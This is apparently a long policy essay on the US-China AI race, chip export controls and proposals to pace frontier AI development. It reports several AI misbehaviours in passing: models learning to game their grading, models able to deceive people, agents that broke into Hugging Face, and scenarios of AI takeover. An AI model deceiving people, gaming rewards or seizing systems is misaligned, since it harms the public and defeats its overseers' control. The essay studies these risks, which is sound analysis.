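The paper scores the possible outcomes from one country's point of view, starting with the scores a supporter of racing might give and then revising them.

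| Outcome | Supporter of racing | After counting the added risks | After doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the choice that is better whatever the rival does. That is strictly correct, but only because racing and holding back both score 3 in the last column if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. So racing is never worse and sometimes better, unless a country's choice affects what its rival does.

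The authors think it does, and their conclusion depends on it. Let *p* be the chance that China races if the United States races, and *q* the chance that it races if the United States holds back. The expected scores for the United States are

racing: 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*

holding back: 3(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 3 − 3*q*

Holding back is better when *q* is less than two-thirds of *p*. If China would certainly race against a racing America, American restraint has to bring the chance of China racing below 67%. If that chance was only 60%, restraint has to bring it below 40%. The paper's scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, so these percentages are illustrative. Still, under the paper's own assumptions, restraint is better only if it has a fairly large effect on the rival.

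Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless. They note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would lower the table's score for a two-sided race. But a rival racing alone could also cause extinction, so the score for that outcome would have to fall too.

The paper's arguments count more against light regulation at home than against chip controls. The loss of time and labour for safety research is a reason not to hurry American developers, but not obviously a reason to let Chinese developers go faster. A government could accept nearly all of the paper's claims about safety research, regulate its own companies strictly and keep the chip controls, provided the controls did not push China into racing.

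It is also uncertain whether the United States is racing in the paper's sense. According to the paper, nobody was racing in 2025, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models' weights. A government may also leave companies alone because it dislikes regulation. The companies can still hurry, and safety researchers lose the same amount of time whatever the government's motive.

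### How much speed do looser rules buy?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes a bargain in which governments give up safety rules in the hope of winning the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if a temporary increase in speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down appreciably, and winning brings more security than the abandoned rules would have provided. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

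He points to how quickly Chinese models narrowed the American lead. The best American model's advantage on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU figure probably overstates how far the gap closed, because two models near full marks will have similar scores even if they differ widely on harder work. The 2026 estimates of six to nine months suggest that a short lead remains.

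Abiri's evidence that good rules impose little burden comes mostly from other industries. A British scheme that let financial firms test new products under supervision cut authorisation time by 40%. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in recent years. Both examples show that regulation can become faster. But American AI developers currently need no approval, so the examples don't show that a new approval requirement would impose little burden on them.

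His Chinese example is more relevant. China has required security assessments and content reviews for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited about six months for its assessment. Many later models passed in weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit. The United States is therefore competing against a regulated rival, though reviewing what a chatbot says about politics may do little to prevent a catastrophe. The six-month wait also shows that a badly prepared approval system can delay a model by as long as the whole American lead.

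Abiri acknowledges that bad regulation is expensive. His evidence supports careful design better than it supports his suggestion that there is no trade-off.

Supporters of speed also say that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Abiri replies that researchers with full access to today's models still struggle to fix deception and other failures, and that regulators could require testing and gradual release without stopping research. This reply works well for rules on release, but less well when the danger comes from a model that a company is already using internally, because the research and the risk are then in the same place.

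His most useful point is that building a safe system first does not keep the technology in safe hands if others can copy it and remove the safeguards. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and people soon built many altered versions. Anthropic likewise believes that Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly by distilling American models.

If that is right, American rules can also reduce foreign risk. A rule that delays a dangerous capability in the United States also delays every foreign system that would have copied it, and a rule that requires better security makes copying harder. The benefit depends on how much foreign developers rely on copying. A Chinese developer that could have reached the same capability alone would use the delay to catch up.

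### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues wrote more than a year after *Against racing to AGI*, when the Trump administration was talking more explicitly about winning. Two of the three authors also wrote the earlier paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the same conclusion. The new paper discusses war more fully and replies directly to the lead argument.

It describes three dangers of a race: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI. The danger of losing is not by itself an argument against the current policy, because it can also be a reason to race faster.

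The risk of war is a problem for the lead argument in particular, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. The reason gets stronger as the rival's lead grows. The paper considers such an attack unlikely at present, since both countries have nuclear weapons and many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But it argues that the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, which is also when supporters of the lead argument most want the United States to be far ahead.

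Rendall and colleagues are replying to Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of an American lead for extra safety work. The plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then to accept American terms. It also needs an American government that values safety enough to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would be aligned, and that an American monopoly on such a system could help a would-be dictator at home.

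A lead could still be useful. A later administration might have different priorities and would presumably rather inherit a lead of a year than a month. The objection is that the plan depends on a future government's restraint while the present one declines to require any.

### The acceleration inside Anthropic

Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at the American company Anthropic between August and October 2026. They had unusual access for outsiders, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

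The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores and found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

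METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. One company's scores on tasks with clear answers are weak evidence for that extrapolation.

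The figures lend some support to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry about time. At 1.9 times the old pace, safety researchers have about 53% as long as before to work with models at each level of ability. At 1.4 times the old pace they have 71% as long, and at 1.1 times, 91%. The loss of time could range from slight to severe, and METR's estimate does not measure how much faster safety research has become.

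Outsiders cannot easily check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution against the spread of dangerous methods, but it also means that competition prevents the public from seeing how quickly the risk is growing.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are also getting harder to measure, based on METR's own tests of abilities relevant to AI research.

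### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. The company's public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up from AI that was significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

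METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

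So the frontier is moving quickly at home, although Anthropic and its outside reviewer both thought the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, judged whether it had reached it and decided what the public could read about it. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Outside review evidently caught a problem, but Anthropic had invited the reviewers, and no law required it to accept their judgment.

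### What some experts expect

Some experts on the technology think the danger is large. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter in September 2026.

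These estimates are personal judgments, and nobody has a record of successful forecasts about human extinction. People who expect AI to be dangerous are also more likely to make a career of studying the danger. Neither man divided his estimate between American and foreign developers. Still, three years is a short time, and if American companies keep their lead that long, the first system capable of a takeover would probably be American.

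### The careless follower

Defenders of the current policy have a good reply to this argument. Even if Congress passed excellent laws and every American system became safe, a careless foreign developer could still reach the same abilities some months later, and the laws would only have postponed the catastrophe. If the laws also slowed American companies enough to put them in second place, the companies' greater safety would do little to reduce the danger.

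The reply is right that domestic safety is not enough. But the follower's carelessness matters only if the world has already survived the leader reaching the same abilities, and chip controls do not help with that. The reply is therefore a reason to restrain both the leader and the follower. It is a reason to leave the leader alone only if rules would delay the leader so much that the follower caught up or went ahead.

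Those who make the reply also need to explain what the United States would do in the months before the follower caught up. American AI systems could help find and repair software vulnerabilities or prepare people for biological attacks. But they could be trusted with that work only if their developers could control them, so even defending against careless foreigners depends on domestic safety.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could also use the time to share what it learns about alignment, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. During the Cold War, it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research would help a foreign developer that did not know how to make its systems safe. It would do much less about one that knew how but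 skipped the work to save time, so the case for denying chips to that developer remains.

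## The case for chip controls joined to domestic rules

People who believe that both careless foreign developers and the strongest American systems are dangerous tend to want chip controls abroad and binding rules at home. They think the controls create time for safety work, but they doubt that anyone will use it that way unless a law requires it.

An eight-month lead does nothing to reduce the danger from American companies' own models if the companies use all of it to build stronger ones. Some of that time has to go into testing, security and alignment research. A company that does this alone loses ground to its American competitors, so the law would have to require it of all of them.

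Domestic rules depend on chip controls in turn, because a government can slow its own companies only so far before a foreign one passes them. Chip controls widen the domestic companies' lead, so rules can use up more of it before that happens.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI, which means deliberately slowing the most dangerous research or moving its resources to safety or practical use. They argued that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, with AI systems writing and running the experiments that produce better AI systems. They said this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace was a good way to deal with them.

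The letter offered little evidence for these claims. The following month, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined them in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found good evidence that automation is advancing. The length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers given similar time achieved 23%.

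It was less clear in August whether AI had begun to improve faster as a result. Anthropic's measurements suggested that it had, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent acceleration. METR's study of Anthropic, which pointed to roughly a doubling of speed, came out three months later. Fist and colleagues had mostly qualitative arguments for the dangers of automation and the value of pacing, but they thought these were strong enough to justify preparing.

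### Pacing with a condition attached

Under the Institute for Progress plan, the government would work out in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. Illustrative thresholds include an AI system that can cheaply break a widely used form of encryption, or a misalignment incident that does more than a certain amount of harm. The plan wouldn't slow any research until a company crossed a threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move chips and researchers from that research to serving customers, building applications, making AI safer or making society harder to attack. AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

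Since no company may ever cross a threshold, the authors recommend only measures that meet five criteria:

1. The measure targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never materialise.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
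5. It does not set up a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Slowing research today fails the requirement that a measure be worth having even if the danger never arrives. Chip controls belong in a safety plan because of the rule against putting the more cautious side at a disadvantage. If a country regulates its own developers and its rival does not, the more cautious country will fall behind unless something also slows the rival.

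The domestic duties that meet these criteria are light. Congress would require companies to publish their plans for managing the risks of automated research and the documents that set out how their models should behave. Companies would have to report incidents involving models they use only internally, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The Institute for Progress believes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the reporting duty would fill a gap. But the duty would still let companies decide whether to reveal how much of their research is now done by AI.

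CAISI, the federal office that tests models, would get at least $84 million a year, 184 staff and a direct line to a senior official. It could place staff inside AI companies. It would also write guidelines on where to set the thresholds and how companies should move their resources after crossing one, though the proposal does not call for anyone to commit to following them.

A better-funded CAISI might see the danger coming, but the plan's weak point is that none of its 23 recommendations gives an agency legal power to make a company respond. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains why capacity still matters in commenting on a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed office would miss deadlines,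 so the tests would mean little. A well-staffed one would at least finish them, though the developer could still ignore the results.

### A lead of two years

The recommendations on China are more forceful. The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, a campaign against distillation, and much better protection against model theft. It credits existing controls with giving the United States about ten times China's AI compute and estimates that this produces a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more months, according to a US industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

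The sum works if another tenfold increase in the compute advantage is worth as much as the existing one:

8 months (existing lead) + 8 months (second tenfold) + 7 months (no distillation) = 23 months

An advantage well over a hundredfold would bring the total past two years, so the figure is consistent with the others. But every measure has to succeed, including some that depend on Congress or allied governments.

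According to the paper, American companies "could then shift compute resources" from automated research to alignment, security and commercial use. But they could also spend the extra time on more automated research. The plan does much more to create a long lead than to make companies use it for safety.

Some uses of the time do not require companies to slow down. In August the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. That left about four months to use American AI to find and repair weaknesses in the software that banks, hospitals and power companies rely on, but biological defences would take longer.

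### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay behind his September call for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) explains why he once thought slowing down made little sense. The models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, so extra time would have been wasted. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, which makes them both dangerous and worth studying.

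Two things changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also behaved in a way he thought could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

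He proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed itself to this and wants governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They need the government's help, because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult.
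- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying that each side complies.

Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned these steps into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Amodei still wants to hold "the line on export controls", and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants pacing.

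Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei has not delayed Anthropic's public share sale despite his concern. Karpf's reply is a good objection to voluntary evaluators and a reason to give them legal backing, which Amodei says he wants for the whole industry.

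Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", partly because China could dominate democracies militarily. As Bauschard (2026) summarises the argument in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. An eight-month lead is too short for the United States to take that much extra time and stay ahead, so his plan depends on chip controls widening the lead, China slowing down too, or both.

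### Four ways to slow American companies

The employees' letter prompted the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to work out what the US government could do on its own. The group spent most of a week on the proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* and presents them as tentative. They go much further than the Institute for Progress plan.

| Option | What companies would have to do | How the government would check |
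|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | Auditors follow where the compute goes |
| Compute floors | Use at least, say, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | Auditors check the shares and the publications |
| Older models only | Use AI in their research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier | Auditors review what the AI systems inside the company are doing |
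| Risk cap | Keep the estimated risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level | Several outside assessors estimate the risk, and the government averages their figures |

The group would begin with a stopgap pause if dangerous abilities were close, then move to either the compute floors or the limit on models, and add the risk cap once good assessors existed. It believes the government could impose some form of pacing today with almost no preparation.

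The publication rule is a clever way to discourage cheating. Safety research and capabilities research overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart, and a company could pass off one as the other. If the company has to publish the work, it gains little by cheating, because its competitors get the results while it pays for the compute. However, researchers may avoid testing their ideas on the company's best methods for fear of revealing them. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the system worked.

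A risk cap would reward companies for anything that makes their systems safer, whereas the other options mostly reward going slowly. It would also depend on human judgment, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. The numbers show how much danger the group thinks might remain. It supposes, as an example, that at full speed AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A cap might reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, this comes to roughly 1% per company per month:

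1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The calculation assumes that the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. If pacing stretched it to 30 months, the same monthly cap would allow a total risk of about 60%, and the cap would have to fall to about 0.6% to compensate. In the group's example, a 40% chance of takeover counts as success if China does not cooperate, so the group would much prefer an international agreement like the one in its *AI 2040: Plan A*.

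### If China starts to catch up

The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The newsletter essay *America First* speculates along similar lines and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of US models.

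If China came close anyway, the United States would speed up again. But the AI Futures Project also argues that slowing down is most valuable late, when AI systems are strong enough to be very dangerous and to do useful safety research. A government that sped up only when China was about to catch up could well end up racing at that stage. It would also need to know how good China's unreleased models were.

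Racing might not preserve the lead either, because China could steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. The group thinks slower progress and a rush to improve security might leave the United States further ahead when it mattered.

### How much of the lead would rules cost?

Opponents can agree that a lead should be used for safety and still object that domestic rules would use it up too soon. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the loss in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten post written before California's law took effect. He considered the duties in the main safety bills of the time, which would require large companies to publish safety policies, test for abilities that could cause mass casualties, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

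He estimates that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, about $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. Since he expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of about 1%. He adds another 1% for what he thinks safety advocates will ask for next, mainly outside audits and chips that report their location.

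Training that costs 2% more reduces a tenfold compute advantage to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8. Alexander stops there, but the Institute for Progress figure of eight months for a tenfold advantage gives a rough conversion into time. If every tenfold step is worth the same, multiplying the cost of training by *c* shortens the lead by

8 × log₁₀(*c*) months

| Change | US compute advantage | Lead lost |
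|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 0 |
| Training costs 2% more | 9.8 times | 2 days |
| Training costs 10% more | 9.1 times | 10 days |
| Training costs twice as much | 5 times | 2.4 months |
| US sells China far more advanced chips | about 2 times | 5.6 months |

The last row uses an Institute for Progress projection, cited by Alexander, of the effect of a proposal to relax the chip controls. He points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules have also favoured selling China more chips, which would damage the lead far more than the rules would.

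His estimate rests on guesses about budgets and on what unnamed people in the industry told him. It is also sensitive to the price of a training run. If the run cost $2.5 billion, the same testing would add 1% to the cost. The insiders' tenfold adjustment would raise that to 10%, which would still delay the United States by only about ten days.

Delay is a more serious problem, because a percentage of the training budget does not measure it well. A compulsory 30-day test might cost a company little money and still shorten the lead in released models by a month. The strongest contrary figure is the ten-month wait implied by David Sacks's comparison with drug approval, but none of the bills Alexander priced would create such a process. The burden of a rule therefore depends mostly on whether a company has to wait for an answer before going ahead.

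Companies that comply with California's law or the European Union's rules could now provide better evidence. The EU rules require them to assess risks, test models and report incidents, and the EU gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. The evidence would need to separate lost time from money spent, and frontier developers from the many smaller firms that other AI laws cover. Alexander thinks one of those other laws, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, could hold back the use of AI by schools, hospitals and small businesses, but it is not the kind of rule that people worried about catastrophe are asking for.

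### Evidence from China's own rules

In the *Lawfare* article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also argue that domestic regulation does not have to slow a country down. Like Abiri, they point to China's compulsory reviews. Over 700 generative models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, and Chinese models still improved quickly.

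This shows that a country can review models before release and remain competitive, but the article doesn't estimate how much faster Chinese developers would have progressed without the reviews. It concedes that heavy rules can entrench big companies and cites Europe's lack of frontier developers as a warning, though it attributes that lack partly to a shortage of venture capital.

They would not combine chip controls with domestic rules, because they think denial has failed. In their view, the controls pushed China to build cheaper, more open AI while the American lead narrowed. But their best example of a badly designed restriction involves an American company's models. On 12 June 2026, BIS told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users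 by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later reversed the decision on Fable 5.

An American company thus lost the use of its best products overnight, in a country with almost no binding federal safety rules. Alexander and the Institute for Progress both argue that governments without a prepared response tend to overreact when something goes wrong, and the episode supports that argument. A modest testing system, with known thresholds and a narrower remedy, might have harmed Anthropic less.

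### Rules that are meant to cost time

Alexander's estimate covers reporting, testing and audits, but not the caps on research or the pause that critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, have in mind. The AI Futures Project's compute floors, for example, are much more restrictive and would leave 5% of a company's compute for improving its models. Leading companies now use more compute for developing models than for serving customers, according to the Institute for Progress. If development takes half of a company's compute, cutting it to 5% is a tenfold reduction. That alone would cancel a tenfold American advantage if Chinese companies changed nothing, though the lead would take time to disappear.

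Security falls between the cheap rules and the expensive ones. Describing security practices to a regulator costs little, but protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service is a large engineering project. The Institute for Progress cites estimates of $277 million to $345 million for one highly secure data centre that would run models for customers or government, and no commercial AI data centre comes close to the highest standard. Better security would also protect the lead from theft, so some of this spending could be worthwhile even in a race. Alexander makes the same point about chip location tracking, which would help catch smugglers. He thinks the total effect of safety rules on the lead is so small that it could be positive.

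A problem for the combined policy is that the rules that delay labs least mostly produce information. A government can learn from them that a model is dangerous, and a company may be embarrassed into fixing it, but they do not make anyone stop. The rules that turn a lead into time for safety research cause more delay because they are meant to use up some of the lead. Showing that incident reports take two days therefore does not address fears about a cap on research.

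A defender of the cap has to argue that the months of delay it causes will reduce the danger more than the smaller lead will increase it. Conditional pacing makes this easier to argue, because the government would impose only the rules that cause little delay now and save the lead to use when evidence of danger was stronger. But it would need to have the legal power to impose the slower rules by then, and the Institute for Progress plan does not provide it. Amodei's outline for legislation comes closer, since it includes a speed limit.

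## The case that denying chips raises the risk

Some critics of the current policy think the main danger lies in American laboratories. They would add domestic rules and can leave the chip controls in place. Others think that denying China chips makes a catastrophe more likely because of how China responds, and they would relax the controls or trade them for an agreement.

This argument holds only if China responds to the controls in ways that add more danger than the controls remove by slowing Chinese developers.

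### An answering race

In a security dilemma, a government acts to make itself safer, its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, and the rival's precautions leave both less safe. Withholding chips from China starts this process. Washington may only want to keep them out of Chinese weapons programmes, but to Beijing this looks like an attempt to hold China back permanently in a technology that could decide the military balance. China then spends more on AI and develops it more urgently, and American officials take the effort as proof that they were right to worry.

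*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, makes this case at length. It argues that the goal of controlling compute was at first to stop anyone from misusing AI, but later narrowed to stopping China. American officials also came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, which gives China a reason to fear American success. In the essay's worst case, Beijing thinks American companies are close to AGI and moves against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, when it would otherwise have left the island alone.

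Some of the alarm probably comes from American talk about winning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that the chief executive of the American AI company Scale AI addressed to Trump just after his inauguration, with the words "America Must Win the AI War." A government could restrict chips without using that language.

China has retaliated against export controls. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Each government then suspended its measure as part of a trade truce. But not every Chinese restriction responded to chip controls. The rare-earth limits of April 2025 came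 two days after a large increase in American tariffs.

Retaliation of this kind hurts carmakers and electronics firms, but it does little to raise the risk of an AI catastrophe unless the dispute escalates. The truce suggests that retaliation can also lead both sides to back down.

There is less evidence that the controls have provoked a race to AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI to improve a wide range of industries. Chan (2026) also cited China's national AI plan of 2017, which predates the 2022 controls by five years. So three and a half years after the controls began, China was still pursuing an ambition it had held before them. Beijing could change its aims, though, if it came to believe that AGI was near and that the United States would get there alone.

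### Secrecy and missing chips

Governments and companies that believe they are in a race have reason to hide what they are building. According to the Cairo Review essay, the most capable American systems will probably stay unreleased, so even allies will be unable to judge how close anyone is to AGI. A government that cannot judge its rival's progress may assume the worst.

American developers keep a lot secret, but commercial competition explains this at least as well as chip controls do. Chinese developers still publish the weights of many of their best models. If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that the controls encouraged this openness, denying China chips has so far made Chinese AI less secret, but also easier to misuse.

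Smuggling is a more convincing worry. It is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged routes, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argues that smuggling could make it harder to verify a deal between the United States and China to limit AI training. China could not account for smuggled chips whose location it did not know, so the United States would suspect a secret project. For such a deal, Kokotajlo says, Beijing's ability to find these chips matters more than Washington's.

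This objection applies to leaky controls, and strict enforcement would address it as well as repeal would. Kokotajlo would accept either. The November rule on overseas data centres could increase smuggling in the meantime, since Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips abroad have more reason to buy them illegally.

### A chip industry beyond American reach

Denial works because China needs foreign chips. But a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei revenue and lets it learn from demanding customers. Chinese chips are not yet good enough or plentiful enough to replace foreign ones. If they become so, Washington will no longer be able to slow Chinese AI by withholding American chips, and it will have less to offer in negotiations.

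Chan describes a Chinese effort to bring nearly the whole chip supply chain inside the country in the face of American controls. But the effort is much older than the controls. China set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan made chips a priority the following year. Since China wanted independence then, it would presumably want it now even if Nvidia could sell there freely.

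The controls may still have both sped up and slowed China's chip programme. They gave Chinese AI companies a reason to choose domestic chips they would otherwise have passed over, but restrictions on chipmaking machines made those chips harder to produce. The critics' argument holds only if the first effect was larger, and the programme's age does not show whether it was.

Developers short of chips also have a reason to get more out of the ones they have. Chatham House gives the example of DeepSeek, which built a strong, cheap model by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Such methods could make any attempt to govern AI through chips, including a treaty, harder because a dangerous model would need less hardware. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, since developers with plenty of chips also gain from using them efficiently. Chatham House would still keep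 export controls and add other measures with allies, such as compute thresholds and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The boldest claim in the Cairo Review essay is that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will keep blocking one, because no such regime can work without China. Kokotajlo is more cautious and says the controls have probably made cooperation less likely.

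China still discussed AI with the United States after the chip controls began, so the controls may not have damaged relations so severely. Chinese officials attended the first official AI talks between the two countries, in Geneva in May 2024, though they complained there about American restrictions. That November, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

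Contact between the US and China increased in 2026. At a May summit in Beijing, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held a first AI dialogue in September during their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited the United States later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also let the two sides share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

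BIS then released its remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two leaders still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

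This is good evidence that chip controls do not stop China from talking, but weaker evidence that they do no harm, because the talks have produced little. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

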